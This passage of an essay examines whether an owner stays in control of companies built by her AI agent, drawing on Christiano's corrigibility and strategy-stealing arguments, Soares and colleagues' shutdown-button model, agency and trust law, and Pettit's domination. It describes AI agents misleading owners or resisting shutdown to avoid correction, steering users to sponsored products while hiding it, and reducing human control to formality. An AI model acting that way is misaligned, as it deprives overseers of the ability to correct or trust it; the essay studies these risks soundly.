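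The owner is unlikely to lose legal ownership of her 60 companies as long as their papers name her. The risk may be greater for the agents that her agent has created, and for any digital wallets they have opened, if nothing in their records leads back to her. Being traceable also helps other people more than it helps her. A court looking into the truck company can trace it to her, but she won't know to look for the company if she has forgotten it exists. Fagan is writing about software without a known owner, which is a different problem from hers. Still, if his argument is right, she could lose legal ownership of some of her holdings because neither she nor anyone else kept track of them.

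### Selling the warehouse company

Suppose she wants to sell one of her oldest companies, which runs a warehouse. It has guaranteed $200,000 of debt for each of eleven newer companies, $2.2 million in total. Without these guarantees, it would sell for $900,000.

| | What they need to know | Where they could learn it without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | That the guarantees exist, that there are only eleven, and whether selling the guarantor would put the eleven loans in default | The lenders, if she knows which ones to ask |
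| The buyer | How likely each borrower is to fail, and how much the warehouse company would then get back from it | The accounts of eleven companies that he isn't buying |
| A court, if they fall out | Who signed and with what authority, what the guarantee says, what is owed, and what the owner told the buyer | The documents and witnesses that the two sides bring |

If each borrower has a 3% chance of failing, and the warehouse company would recover half of what it paid out, the guarantees are expected to cost $33,000. A buyer who knew this might take about that much off the price, but one who couldn't find out might assume a 20% chance of failure and take off $220,000. The agent did nothing wrong, and the guarantees were cheap for what they achieved, but the owner would still lose $187,000 because she can't show the buyer how little they are expected to cost.

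The buyer would also want to know whether the borrowers are likely to fail together. If they all depend on the same software, the expected cost is still $33,000, but there could be a 3% chance that the warehouse company has to pay out $2.2 million at once, more than twice what it is worth.

She could promise to repay the buyer for anything the guarantees cost him, but she would still bear the risk after the sale, without knowing how large it is. Or she could ask the lenders to release the warehouse company from the guarantees. They would probably want their money back or another guarantor, and the obvious candidates are her other companies.

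The court has the easiest job because it deals with one dispute after the event and can order people to produce documents. It doesn't have to decide whether the guarantees were wise or why she owns a warehouse. The ownership view therefore describes the court's role well, but the price depends on what other people can find out. Fagan notes that property with an unclear owner is hard to sell or borrow against. Nobody doubts who owns the warehouse company, but its unclear debts have a similar effect.

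### Who else understands the firm

A shareholder in a listed company can sell within seconds at a price that she did nothing to work out. Analysts, lenders and competing investors have studied the firm, and their buying and selling moves the price. She can afford to be ignorant because they aren't. Hanson's mechanism also relies on such people. Auditors check the results that the owner watches, and when she replaces a manager, the remaining staff can tell the new one how things work. (Real corporate groups have collapsed with all of these people in place, so even their knowledge isn't always enough.)

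The owner's 60 companies aren't traded on a stock market, so they have no share price, and only the agent knows how they fit together. She can still collect the profits, but she can't easily tell whether they are as good as they look, what a company is worth, or whether a new agent could take over without breaking something.

The best reply for a defender of the ownership view is that a firm can be understood by an AI instead of a person. An agent from a different developer could read all 9,000 contracts, estimate the risk in the guarantees, and advise a buyer or take over the companies. If its work was good and didn't depend on the first agent's claims, the owner would be in much the same position as an ordinary shareholder. This seems right, so the view could hold even in a world where no human understands what she owns.

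Legal ownership isn't enough if only the agent understands the holdings. The owner would still have the title, the profits and the debts, but she couldn't sell at a price that other people had checked. Even the passive shareholders whom Berle and Means worried about could do that.

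## The view that a loyal agent keeps its principal in control

The owner of the 60 companies told her agent to build something lasting and to keep her in charge. If she can't sell a company without the agent's help, it has arguably done only half its job. People who trust in loyalty can say that a better agent would have foreseen this and treated her control as one of its goals, so she wouldn't need a court, a rival or a second AI to protect her control.

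Paul Christiano, whose warnings Hanson was answering, makes a version of this argument. His claim covers only aligned agents, which for the owner's purposes means loyal ones, and he worries a great deal that people will fail to build them.

### Influence that the owner can use later

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with their own aims control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. One might hope that people would then decide what happens to about 99% of the future. Jessica Taylor had argued for this by symmetry. The people can be split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems have. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, the groups and the AI systems should all end up with equal shares.

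The argument fails if the AI systems have strategies that people can't match. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy the systems could use, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an idea in game theory.

Influence is flexible when the people who hold it can decide later what to do with it. Cash is very flexible, while a 30-year lease on a cold store is useful mainly to someone who wants to keep things cold. Christiano cares about flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI system that wants only to make paperclips does know, and one might expect this to give it a head start. But most ways of getting rich work equally well whatever the money is for. A loyal agent can follow the same plan as a disloyal one, Christiano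 writes, except that the money goes into the loyal agent's bank account. (He presumably means an account that it runs for its principal, though the difference matters a good deal to the owner.)

The loyal agent can search for good plans the same way its rival does and find plans that are about as good, without having to watch the rival and copy each move.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers a failure to align AI the most important. Some of the others would affect even a loyal agent. Such an agent takes its aims from its owner, so anyone who can change her mind can redirect it. She may also have scruples about how she makes money, and a rival without them could exploit that. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were.

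### Control as part of the instruction

None of this helps the owner if the influence ends up with her agent instead of her. Christiano addressed this in the comments under his post, mostly in reply to Wei Dai, his most persistent critic there. He has in mind an agent with broader instructions than to start a car company. They are closer to earning money and then to "make sure that I remain in control of that company and its profits". He added that an instruction to acquire flexible influence for her would be better still.

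His earlier post *Corrigibility* (2017) includes control in a broader list of what he wanted from AI. It describes systems that help him find and correct his mistakes in building them, keep him informed, improve his decisions, acquire resources while he stays "in effective control of them", and make sure that his AI systems keep doing all this. Before the warehouse company guaranteed its eleventh loan, an agent built to this standard would have checked whether its owner could still sell the company.

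Christiano accepts that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so her own opinion can't be the standard. He uses her preference on reflection, which is roughly what she would want if she had thought the matter through. The employees in Anthropic's experiment who rated poor prices as fair would presumably have wanted better ones on reflection.

In the same discussion, Christiano said that "actual preferences" might be a better name, and that the best available way to find out what someone actually prefers is to imagine what they would conclude after careful thought. He didn't claim that this always works. For example, thinking for a long time might make a person more selfish, and her present self might not want an agent that served those later preferences.

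Christiano had said that a corrigible agent serves short-term preferences. Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked whether such an agent would feed people sweets, since people like the taste and avoid sweets mostly for long-term reasons. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about near-future outcomes, which people judge partly by their later consequences. His usual examples are preferences for control, knowledge and resources. The owner's wish to be in charge next year counts as short-term even if her reason for it is a plan that takes 30 years.

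An agent that serves these preferences can put her in a strong position and ask her later what she wants to do with it, so it doesn't have to work out her deepest values and pursue them on its own. This is the most attractive part of Christiano's proposal, because a mistake about her ultimate aims does much less damage if she still has the money and can change course.

But Christiano's idea of control is looser than effective control. The owner could be unable to sell any of her companies without the agent and still be in control by his standard, if she would say so after thinking it over. The state of her 60 companies therefore doesn't prove that the agent failed her. It may have misjudged what she wanted, or correctly predicted that she would accept the arrangement.

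### Strategies that the owner can't follow

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an agent couldn't respect its user's judgement and also compete well. A human user makes all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing her true goals would avoid. An agent that goes along with them will do much worse than one that understands her goals and pursues them directly, especially when other AI systems are ready to exploit her errors. People often fail to see the point of a subtle plan, so an agent that relies on her judgement may be unable to use the plans that matter most.

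He also suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two ways. Christiano had described agents with very narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, to show that his agents were safe, but he described agents that acquire influence to show that they could compete. An owner could easily supervise an agent with such narrow aims, but it wouldn't have built 60 companies.

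Christiano replied that the narrow designs are steps in training. The agent that people end up using would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what is worth having reflect everything that rival systems know. The owner wouldn't have to recognize a valuable resource herself. If she expects what other agents are gathering to be more useful than what hers is gathering, her agent should, by her own standards, gather what they gather.

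Wei Dai answered with a game of chess. Suppose he is playing against a superhuman AI and can see that it is taking up better positions. He knows in general terms that he should get better positions too, but he can't turn this into a move. All he can do is hand over every decision to an AI of his own and let it play to win, ignoring any ideas he has about how to win. Christiano had already said that he had little time for the discussion, and he didn't respond to the example. (He has also argued with the researcher Andrew Critch over how much competition would allow owners to keep.)

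The chess example doesn't refute Christiano, since a player who wants to win might well decide, after thinking it through, to hand over every move. But he has to concede that while an agent can respect her wish to win, and perhaps her wish to be able to stop the game, it can't also follow her opinions about individual moves. The owner would likewise have to accept that the agent can't follow the owner's opinions about individual contracts.

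The commenter riceissa tried to specify how much of the agent's reasoning a user would have to follow. Their list of six things people might mean by "short" and "long" preferences included a distinction, suggested by Wei Dai, between understanding an action and evaluating it with help from AI assistants. Wei Dai then clarified that a user can rely on an AI tutor to understand an action, as long as the understanding ends up in her own head. To evaluate the action, she only has to take part in a procedure that produces a score.

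Wei Dai guessed that Christiano had evaluation in mind, because an agent that does only what people can understand couldn't use a superhuman strategy. Christiano said he didn't use the two terms this way, and that by "preferences on reflection" he meant neither. People with AI help might be a good guide to such preferences, but he regards this as a hypothesis rather than part of the definition.

His standard therefore requires less of the owner than either of Wei Dai's. The agent can serve her preferences on reflection while she neither understands nor evaluates what it does, provided that it predicts her correctly. This makes the agent more competitive, since it can use good plans that she has no way to check, but it also leaves her with no means of telling a correct prediction from a wrong one. (Whether loyalty is worth having if she can't verify it is a separate question.)

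*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses whether AI systems must perform worse to be corrigible. It partly supports Wei Dai, because it reports that nobody had yet specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive. Myopic goals, which cover at most one step ahead, are often corrigible but usually perform worse. The paper then proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses the AI system's own predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, so the system gains nothing by resisting those changes.

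If this works, it answers part of the objection. But *Corrigibility Transformation* defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes people request through designated channels. The owner could have an agent that accepts every request without performing any worse, and still not know which of her 9,000 contracts to ask it to change.

### Pressing stop

The word "corrigible" had a stricter meaning before Christiano broadened it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

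- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the problem.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Under the last requirement, the owner's agent could create an agent for each company only if those agents were corrigible too.

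Soares and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to design an agent with an incentive to behave like this. In their simplest model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a stop button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function for carrying on and another for shutting down when told.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 to the agent, and that there is a 30% chance its owner will press stop. For a cost of 5, it can send her a misleading report that lowers the chance to 10%. If c is its payoff for shutting down when told, then it expects

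0.7 × 100 + 0.3c

if it is honest, and

0.9 × 95 + 0.1c

if it misleads her. Misleading her is better for the agent whenever c is below 77.5. Raising c too far creates the opposite problem. If the agent can spend 5 on frightening her and so raise the chance to 50%, it will do this whenever c is above 112.5. The cheaper these tricks are, the narrower the safe range becomes, until only a payoff of exactly 100 is safe.

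With that payoff, the agent doesn't care whether she presses the button, so it has no incentive to influence her. But it also has no incentive to repair the button if it breaks, which violates the third requirement. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their conditions.

Christiano wanted to avoid this balancing act. The agent in his own *Corrigibility* post turns off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. It can work this out without a detailed picture of human values, since people obviously want a machine to stop when they press its off switch and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano expects smarter agents to get better at predicting such preferences.

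Christiano also expects small errors to shrink. An agent that has learned a slightly distorted version of its owner's wishes can still know that she would want the distortion corrected, so it will help her correct it. When it creates another agent, it will try to give it her real preferences rather than its own faulty copy of them. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents which start close enough to what she wants will move closer. He admits that the argument is "not at all formal". If it holds, it should greatly reassure an owner whose agent has created dozens of others.

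Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's agent could break the 2015 rules when it mattered most. If the agent believed, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would want it to keep running on reflection, it would have reason to resist when she pressed the button to shut it down.

Christiano replied that being corrigible is only one of the things people want from an agent, and that someone might, on reflection, prefer one that wasn't. He said it may still be wise to make agents corrigible in every case, as protection against error. But he also argued that a well-calibrated agent that understands people well enough should be right on average when it decides not to be corrigible, so users shouldn't expect to be unhappy with its decision. Riceissa found this odd. People reflect in order to change their minds, so an agent that acts on the conclusions they would reach will often displease them now.

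I put more weight on Christiano's suggestion about protection than on the agent being right on average. Suppose the owner orders the agent to close the truck company because she no longer trusts its judgement. She loses a good business if the agent is wrong to obey, but if it is wrong to refuse, she loses her means of correcting this mistake and any that follow.

Wei Dai also doubted that the agent's predictions would be reliable. The agent might correctly learn that the owner wants to be able to stop it, but wrongly conclude that she would give up this wish on reflection, because it misjudged how she would reason or started from a mistaken view of her state of mind. Christiano agreed that the agent still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that the main way to fail seemed to be building an agent that isn't.

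*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives this worry some formal support. Carey studied systems that try to learn what people value. Such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown order as long as it can learn something from the order about which actions are valuable. He constructed scenarios in which errors that a programmer might make in the system's model of what people value remove that reason. An agent that is wrongly certain of what the owner wants would learn nothing from her order to close the truck company, and might assume she gave it because she hadn't read the accounts.

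Soares and colleagues give a cruder example, in which programmers tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when the programmers try to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty about which drug works better doesn't extend to the mistake the programmers want to correct.

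Christiano gives a similar warning in *Corrigibility*. If an agent accepts correction only because doing so usually serves the long-term values it shares with its overseer, even a slight difference in their values could make them adversaries. The owner is therefore safer with an agent that stops because she told it to.

### A queen with nowhere to go

An agent could obey its owner's every order and still leave her with no worthwhile orders to give. The mathematician Daniel Murfet illustrates this in *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024) with another game of chess, in which an AI plays White. A human and a second AI play Black together, but the human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves and can also move the queen. In a game of 40 moves, the human would get about seven turns.

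Suppose the human tells the partner to put winning above everything else. The partner plays much better than the human, so the human's turns mostly introduce mistakes. The partner can limit the damage by placing its own pieces so that the queen can reach few squares. The human can still make any legal move with the queen, and the partner hasn't disobeyed or deceived anyone, but those seven turns now hardly affect the game.

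Murfet says people might accept this if it happened by accident, but would object if their partner had arranged it. The owner might likewise mind the guarantees more if the agent had arranged them to make her interference harmless than if they had piled up because they made loans cheaper. The warehouse company would be just as hard for her to sell in either case.

One reader replied that the dilemma comes from the instruction. The human evidently wants both to play and to win, and a perfectly aligned partner would know this and give up some chance of winning so that the queen could move. If the instruction to win had included the human's wish to take part, the human would have no complaint, however the partner played. This is essentially Christiano's position, and it answers the example as Murfet set it up. The owner is better placed than Murfet's chess player because she did tell her agent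 to keep her in charge.

Murfet wasn't sure that anyone could state this wish precisely enough. If someone could, he wrote, the machine would give him "the precise amount of leeway that lets me screw up the game just right", and he saw no fundamental problem with that. But it is a strange kind of control, since the machine decides how much of it the human should have.

He also thought we probably can't know that an AI is completely aligned. If nearly all the AI systems around a person tend to turn her real control into formal control, simply because she makes more mistakes than they do, even a small gap in alignment could matter. This is a conjecture. Murfet offered the game as a metaphor and gave no evidence that AI systems behave this way. But if the conjecture is right, loyalty could fail in a way that Christiano's off switch wouldn't prevent, because nothing would happen to make the owner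 want to press it.

### Three more points of return

Suppose an agent could raise the return on $10 million of its owner's companies from 8% a year to 11% by tying them together with contracts that it constantly adjusts. After ten years the owner would have $28.4 million instead of $21.6 million, but nobody except the agent could take the arrangement apart without wrecking the companies. Whether a loyal agent should do this depends on what it takes loyalty to mean.

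| What the agent goes by | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her approval today | Asks her, and probably gets a yes, because $6.8 million is easier to grasp than the contracts |
| What she can understand | Teaches her how the arrangement works, or does without it |
| What she can evaluate | Goes ahead if advisers or other AI systems give her a sound reason to approve |
| Her preference on reflection | Goes ahead if it predicts that she would agree after thinking it through |
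| The 2015 definition of corrigible | May go ahead, if it doesn't mislead her and she can still change it or turn it off |

The last row may look surprising because Soares and colleagues were concerned with people's ability to correct the AI system, not to sell what it has built. The owner's off switch would work, but she would be very reluctant to use it, since turning off the agent would leave her with $28.4 million of companies that nobody could run.

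Her preference on reflection isn't obvious either. Suppose that if she had to get out without the agent at the end of the ten years, she would lose everything in the arrangement. Judged by expected money alone, the arrangement is still worth having unless the chance that she has to do this is above about 24%. Many owners would take that bet with a tenth of their wealth, but far fewer would take it with all of it. An agent that finds one such arrangement will probably find more, and they would all fail together because they all depend on the same agent. The agent would therefore have to consider them together to predict her answer correctly.

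The agent would also have to estimate the chance that its owner will need to get out, including the chance that its own judgement will get worse. Even a loyal agent could easily underestimate this risk, since whatever is wrong with its judgement may also affect the estimate. Christiano's assurance that a well-calibrated agent will be right on average doesn't help much, because the owner most needs a way out when the agent is badly calibrated.

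An agent that values her control would look for a better arrangement before accepting this one. It might use simpler contracts and keep instructions that another agent could follow, which would lower her return by half a percentage point a year. After ten years she would have $27.1 million, $1.3 million less than under the arrangement that only her agent can unwind. The simpler arrangement would still be the better choice if the other had more than about a 4% chance of losing everything.

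Sometimes the extra return may depend on the owner being unable to back out. A commenter on *Corrigibility* raised a general form of this problem: if people can always overrule their AI systems, other systems have less reason to trust those systems' promises. A reply distinguished making a binding promise from delegating to an AI. The owner could bind herself another way, such as through a legally enforceable contract, and still have an agent that answers to her. The other side would get its commitment, and she could replace the agent without breaking it.

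## The view that loyalty requires an account the principal can test

An agent that answers to its owner will stop when she tells it to. Human agents must also tell their principals what they have done and account for the money. Some would say that an AI agent that doesn't do this isn't fully loyal, however well its 9,000 contracts turn out. An account here means a record and explanation that the owner, or someone she chooses, can check without relying on the agent's word.

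### What the law expects of human agents

US law entitles a principal to an account without her having to bargain for one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made rules that judges widely treat as authoritative, defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, and with few exceptions she can withdraw its authority even if they agreed otherwise. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to give her the facts she would want. Section 8.12 requires it to keep and render accounts of the money and property it handles for her. If it appoints subagents, they become her agents too and owe her the same duties.

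State law is similar. *Ca. Civ. Code § 2020* requires an agent in California to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed. Under New York's *Matter of Djeljaj*, some agents have no duty to account, but anyone who receives money for a principal does. An Arkansas case is closer to the owner's. An agent ran a shop that took in about $398,000 between 1947 and 1953, and the courts held that he had to keep accurate records and give an account to the shop's owner, and that he had completely failed to do so.

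The owner's agent has done better because it files everything, but rendering an account arguably takes more than handing over records. If the shop's manager had kept every till receipt for seven years and delivered them in boxes, the owner still wouldn't have known whether the shop made money.

The law makes an account a normal part of loyal service, but a principal can give up much of this protection. The duty to account in section 8.12 is subject to any agreement between her and the agent. She can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent normally has to tell her the material facts first, but not if she has made it clear that she doesn't want to know them. Arkansas courts have held that a principal who leads an agent to think he needn't account can't complain later about loose bookkeeping if the agent acted in good faith. An owner who ignored three years of reports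 could be in the same position.

An owner's ignorance of what her agent knows can also cost her money. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) discusses the rules of imputation, which determine when the law treats a principal, in her dealings with outsiders, as knowing what her agent knows. If courts extended these rules to AI agents, someone who bought the warehouse company could argue that the owner knew about all eleven guarantees because her agent did.

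### Paula Armitage's trustees

Trust law seems to support the account view more firmly, because English judges recognize some duties that no document can remove. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) is the leading authority on which duties these are.

Paula Armitage was 17 in 1984, when a settlement approved by the High Court put farmland and £30,000 in trust for her. The trustees appointed a company to farm the land whose only directors and shareholders were her mother and grandmother. In 1987 the land sold for £299,000, £175,000 less than its 1984 valuation. She sued the trustees, alleging among other things that they hadn't supervised the company or asked why the value had fallen. But under clause 15 of the settlement, each trustee could be held liable only for losses caused by "his own actual fraud".

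Lord Justice Millett accepted that trustees owe "an irreducible core of obligations", and that there is no trust if the beneficiaries can't enforce anything. The only duty he put in that core was to perform the trusts honestly and in good faith for the benefit of the beneficiaries. He expressly left out skill, care, prudence and diligence. On his test, a trustee is dishonest if he knows that he is acting against the beneficiaries' interests, or is recklessly indifferent to whether he is, even if he gains nothing by it. The clause still protects a trustee who is merely lazy or careless. Armitage's complaints, as her lawyers had worded them, were all consistent with honest incompetence, so the clause defeated them.

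This supports the loyalty view more than the account view. An AI agent that tries to do what its owner wants is by definition honest and acting in good faith, so it would meet all the core requirements without telling the owner anything.

Supporters of the account view can still appeal to the requirement that beneficiaries be able to enforce the duty, since a beneficiary can hardly enforce a duty of honesty if she can't find out that a trustee has been dishonest. In the part of the judgment on time limits for suing, Millett said that every beneficiary is entitled to see the trust accounts. But he didn't include this in the core, and in *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003) the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several smaller jurisdictions, treated disclosure as a matter for the court's discretion. The trust lawyer David Hayton has argued that the core should include a duty to account.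 Millett didn't draw that conclusion, but it is a reasonable inference from what he said about enforcement.

Millett's decision to leave out care is also controversial. Jersey passed a law in 1989 that stops trustees from using exculpation clauses to escape liability for gross negligence. Wilberforce Chambers' *Trustee exculpation* reports that the Privy Council later approved Millett's approach in a Guernsey case, but only by three votes to two.

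### Owners who arrange not to know

Some owners don't want an account of their holdings. Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, a senior US official can put her investments in a blind trust, run by an independent trustee who trades without telling her what he buys. She can't favour a company because she owns part of it if she doesn't know she does. A trustee who sent her a full list of the holdings would break the rules and defeat the purpose of the trust, so loyal service can't always require an account to the owner.

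Several things make her ignorance acceptable. The trustee's mandate is limited to managing investments in line with the general needs she has described, such as more income or long-term growth. Each quarter she may learn the total value of her share. The trustee still owes her a trustee's ordinary duties, and an ethics office has to approve the arrangement. She can also end the trust. When it dissolves, she has to give the ethics office a list of its assets and their values within 30 days, so the trustee needs records good enough to produce one.

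The owner of the 60 companies has almost none of this. Her instruction to "build something lasting" hardly limits what her agent may do, and nobody else has looked at the result. She can dismiss the agent, but she would have to run companies she doesn't understand, whereas the official would typically get back shares and bonds that she could sell within days. The official also decided not to know and could say why, while the owner made no such decision and fell behind with her reading.

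### Who else the agent may be working for

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents can't yet take on an agent's legal duties. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but several parties shape an AI agent's behaviour: the company that trained the model, the host that runs it, the developer who wrote its standing instructions and connected its tools, and the user. The user sees little of what the others have done. Cheong and colleagues conclude that an AI agent's loyalty is inherently divided among these parties. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

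Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who asks an agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

A disloyal agent could cost the owner an extra $25 on each of her 9,000 contracts, or $225,000 in total, without any single contract looking odd. A loyal agent, by definition, wouldn't do this, but the owner would have trouble telling the two apart because their paperwork would be equally neat.

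Cheong and colleagues describe other failures that could affect a perfectly loyal agent. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session, and the agent didn't understand the difference. The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. The amount of computing needed for the same coding task can vary by a factor of 30 between runs, and models tend to underestimate it in advance. An agent could therefore sincerely give its owner a wrong account, so she needs one she can test.

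Cheong and colleagues don't think undivided loyalty to the user would be a good goal either, because such an agent would ignore its provider's safety rules whenever they got in the user's way.

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents. They argue that telling consumers about conflicts of interest isn't enough, because it works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate what they read, and another service to switch to. The same objection applies to an account that is complete but too long to use. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 and which is still a discussion draft, would prohibit agent services from benefiting themselves at their users' expense.

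Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more hopeful. They treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent and look to software engineering for ways to do so. They propose, among other things, that agents explain what they are doing, so that users can stop an action beforehand or correct it afterwards. Their examples include a holiday booking and a social media campaign, which users can judge once they see the details. The owner could judge any one of her contracts this way, but not all of them together.

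### Living with a kind master

Even if the agent never made a mistake, the owner might feel that she had lost some of her freedom. *Republicanism* (1997), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, offers a theory that could explain why. Pettit thinks a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free, because he acts only with his master's permission. Freedom therefore requires more than the absence of interference. Pettit calls the slave's situation domination, which means that one party has the power to interfere in another's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. He later argued that freedom can't depend on how likely interference is, because a prisoner could then make himself freer by charming his guard.

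Pettit doesn't think every restriction is domination, though. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes someone who wants to drink less. She gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he refuses to return it immediately when she asks, he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can have the key back the next day.

The owner looks more like the drinker than the slave. She set the agent's terms and may dismiss it at any time, which no slave can do to a master. But the right to leave gives little protection to someone who can't afford to use it, such as a worker whose employer is the only one in town. If replacing the agent would cost the owner $400,000 in fees and lost business, whoever controls the agent could take nearly that much from her before she would be better off leaving.

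A loyal agent wouldn't take the money, and this time the comparison with a kind master doesn't quite work. The master has his own interests and could decide tomorrow to put them first. The agent has no competing interests, so it is hard to see whose will the owner would be subject to. Pettit's description fits the agent's host much better, because the host is a business that can raise its prices, withdraw the model or change the model's instructions. The owner depends on the host's goodwill even if the agent never gives her cause to complain.

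Pettit's theory supports giving the owner a way to leave her agent more directly than it supports requiring the agent to give her an account. A slave who knows all his master's plans is still a slave. Likewise, an owner who has read every report still depends on her agent if she can't realistically leave it. But an account would make leaving easier, because a new agent would need good records to take over.

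### Humans who serve ants

Serving someone's wishes is harder to define when she lacks the concepts needed to understand the choice. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem through seven fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the first, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When an unexplained disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on huge farms and release them near the ants. Some humans study disease but may only give the ants information, which the ants can't understand. Others may act, but only in ways that ants would recognize, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus.

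The last memoir comes closest to a case of acting on the preferences someone would have on reflection. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

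Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, since the ants would have to be different from what they are to grasp such a choice. The Council could give up on the question and maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

He is writing about AI systems that are as far above people as people are above ants, and he suspects that many researchers have something more modest in mind. He writes that if people could still understand the important choices with enough effort and help, they could usefully take part in them. The owner is in this easier position. People invented leases and guarantees, and she could probably learn in an hour how any one of hers works. But she has never thought about some of the choices, and on some of these she may have no wishes that the agent could follow.

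### What an account adds to loyalty

The argument for an account depends on which of these claims it uses:

- An agent can be loyal even if nobody can tell.
- A principal shouldn't rely on an agent's loyalty without evidence of it.
- Where a principal has no view, her wishes don't settle what loyalty demands.

An agent can be loyal without anyone knowing. Someone who quietly pays a sick friend's rent is loyal even if the friend never finds out, and the trustee of a blind trust can be loyal to an official while telling them almost nothing. So the account view is wrong if it means that an agent must give an account to have a loyal motive. A loyal agent will still usually offer one, because most owners want it.

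Relying on the agent's loyalty is different, because the owner can't see its motive. Its account is worth testing when a disloyal agent would have trouble passing the same test. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her agent is loyal and a 10% chance that its host is steering it towards favoured suppliers. If either kind of agent would send her the same positive report, reading it should leave her at 90%. She could instead compare what the agent has been paying with quotes from outside suppliers. If a loyal agent would pass this test 95% of the time and a steered one 20% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to about 98% and a failure cuts it to 36%.

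Evidence can come from sources other than the agent's account, though. Drivers rely on their brakes because the same brakes have worked in millions of other cars. If thousands of other owners had used the same agent for years without trouble, that would be good evidence too. It would be weaker evidence that the agent has understood this particular owner, and she would still have to check that against her own companies.

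The claim about missing views is the hardest to settle. The owner told her agent to build something lasting but never said for whom. Suppose the agent expects the companies to earn the same whether it puts them into a foundation that would hold them together for a century or keeps them easy to sell. Both plans fit everything she has told it. She may say yes if it asks whether she wants to protect what she has built, but no if it asks whether she wants to stop her son from selling. Her conclusion on reflection could depend on which question she heard first, in which case neither plan would fit her wishes better than the other.

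A Florida statute on powers of attorney, published by the Florida Senate, provides a fallback for agents who have to work with whoever makes the principal's medical decisions. They must carry out the principal's reasonable expectations as far as they know them, and otherwise act in her best interest. This lets an agent act even when it doesn't know what she expects, but someone still has to decide what is best for her, as Conitzer's Council did for the ants.

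The gap is limited, because although the owner has no view about foundations, she doesn't want to overpay for trucks, and loyalty still rules out most of what a bad agent might do. An account can't reveal a preference she doesn't have, but it can show her that there is a choice to make while both plans are still possible, which gives her the chance to form one. This is probably the best argument for an account, because it holds even if the agent is perfectly loyal and she has no doubt of it.

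### Patients who trust their doctors

Patients rarely test what their surgeons tell them, and few people think this foolish. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think an expert has that evidence. Insisting on thinking it through herself would often be less rational, because she would do it badly. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. On this argument, the owner can approve contracts she doesn't understand for the same reason a patient can agree to an operation.

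Hardwig seems right that the principal doesn't need to understand everything herself. But patients have good reason to trust surgeons partly because other people check them. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents have nothing comparable to the institutions that set the standard for human professionals, such as licensing exams, malpractice cases, peer review and insurers who charge more for mistakes. Benchmarks rank models, but a court or a principal can't use them to determine what a careful agent would have done. A patient can also take her scans to a second surgeon because thousands of people know the same anatomy, but only the agent knows how the 60 companies fit together.

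Doctors also have to tell patients a good deal about risks. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, believing that most women told of it would ask for a caesarean and that this wouldn't be in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with serious disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have warned her.

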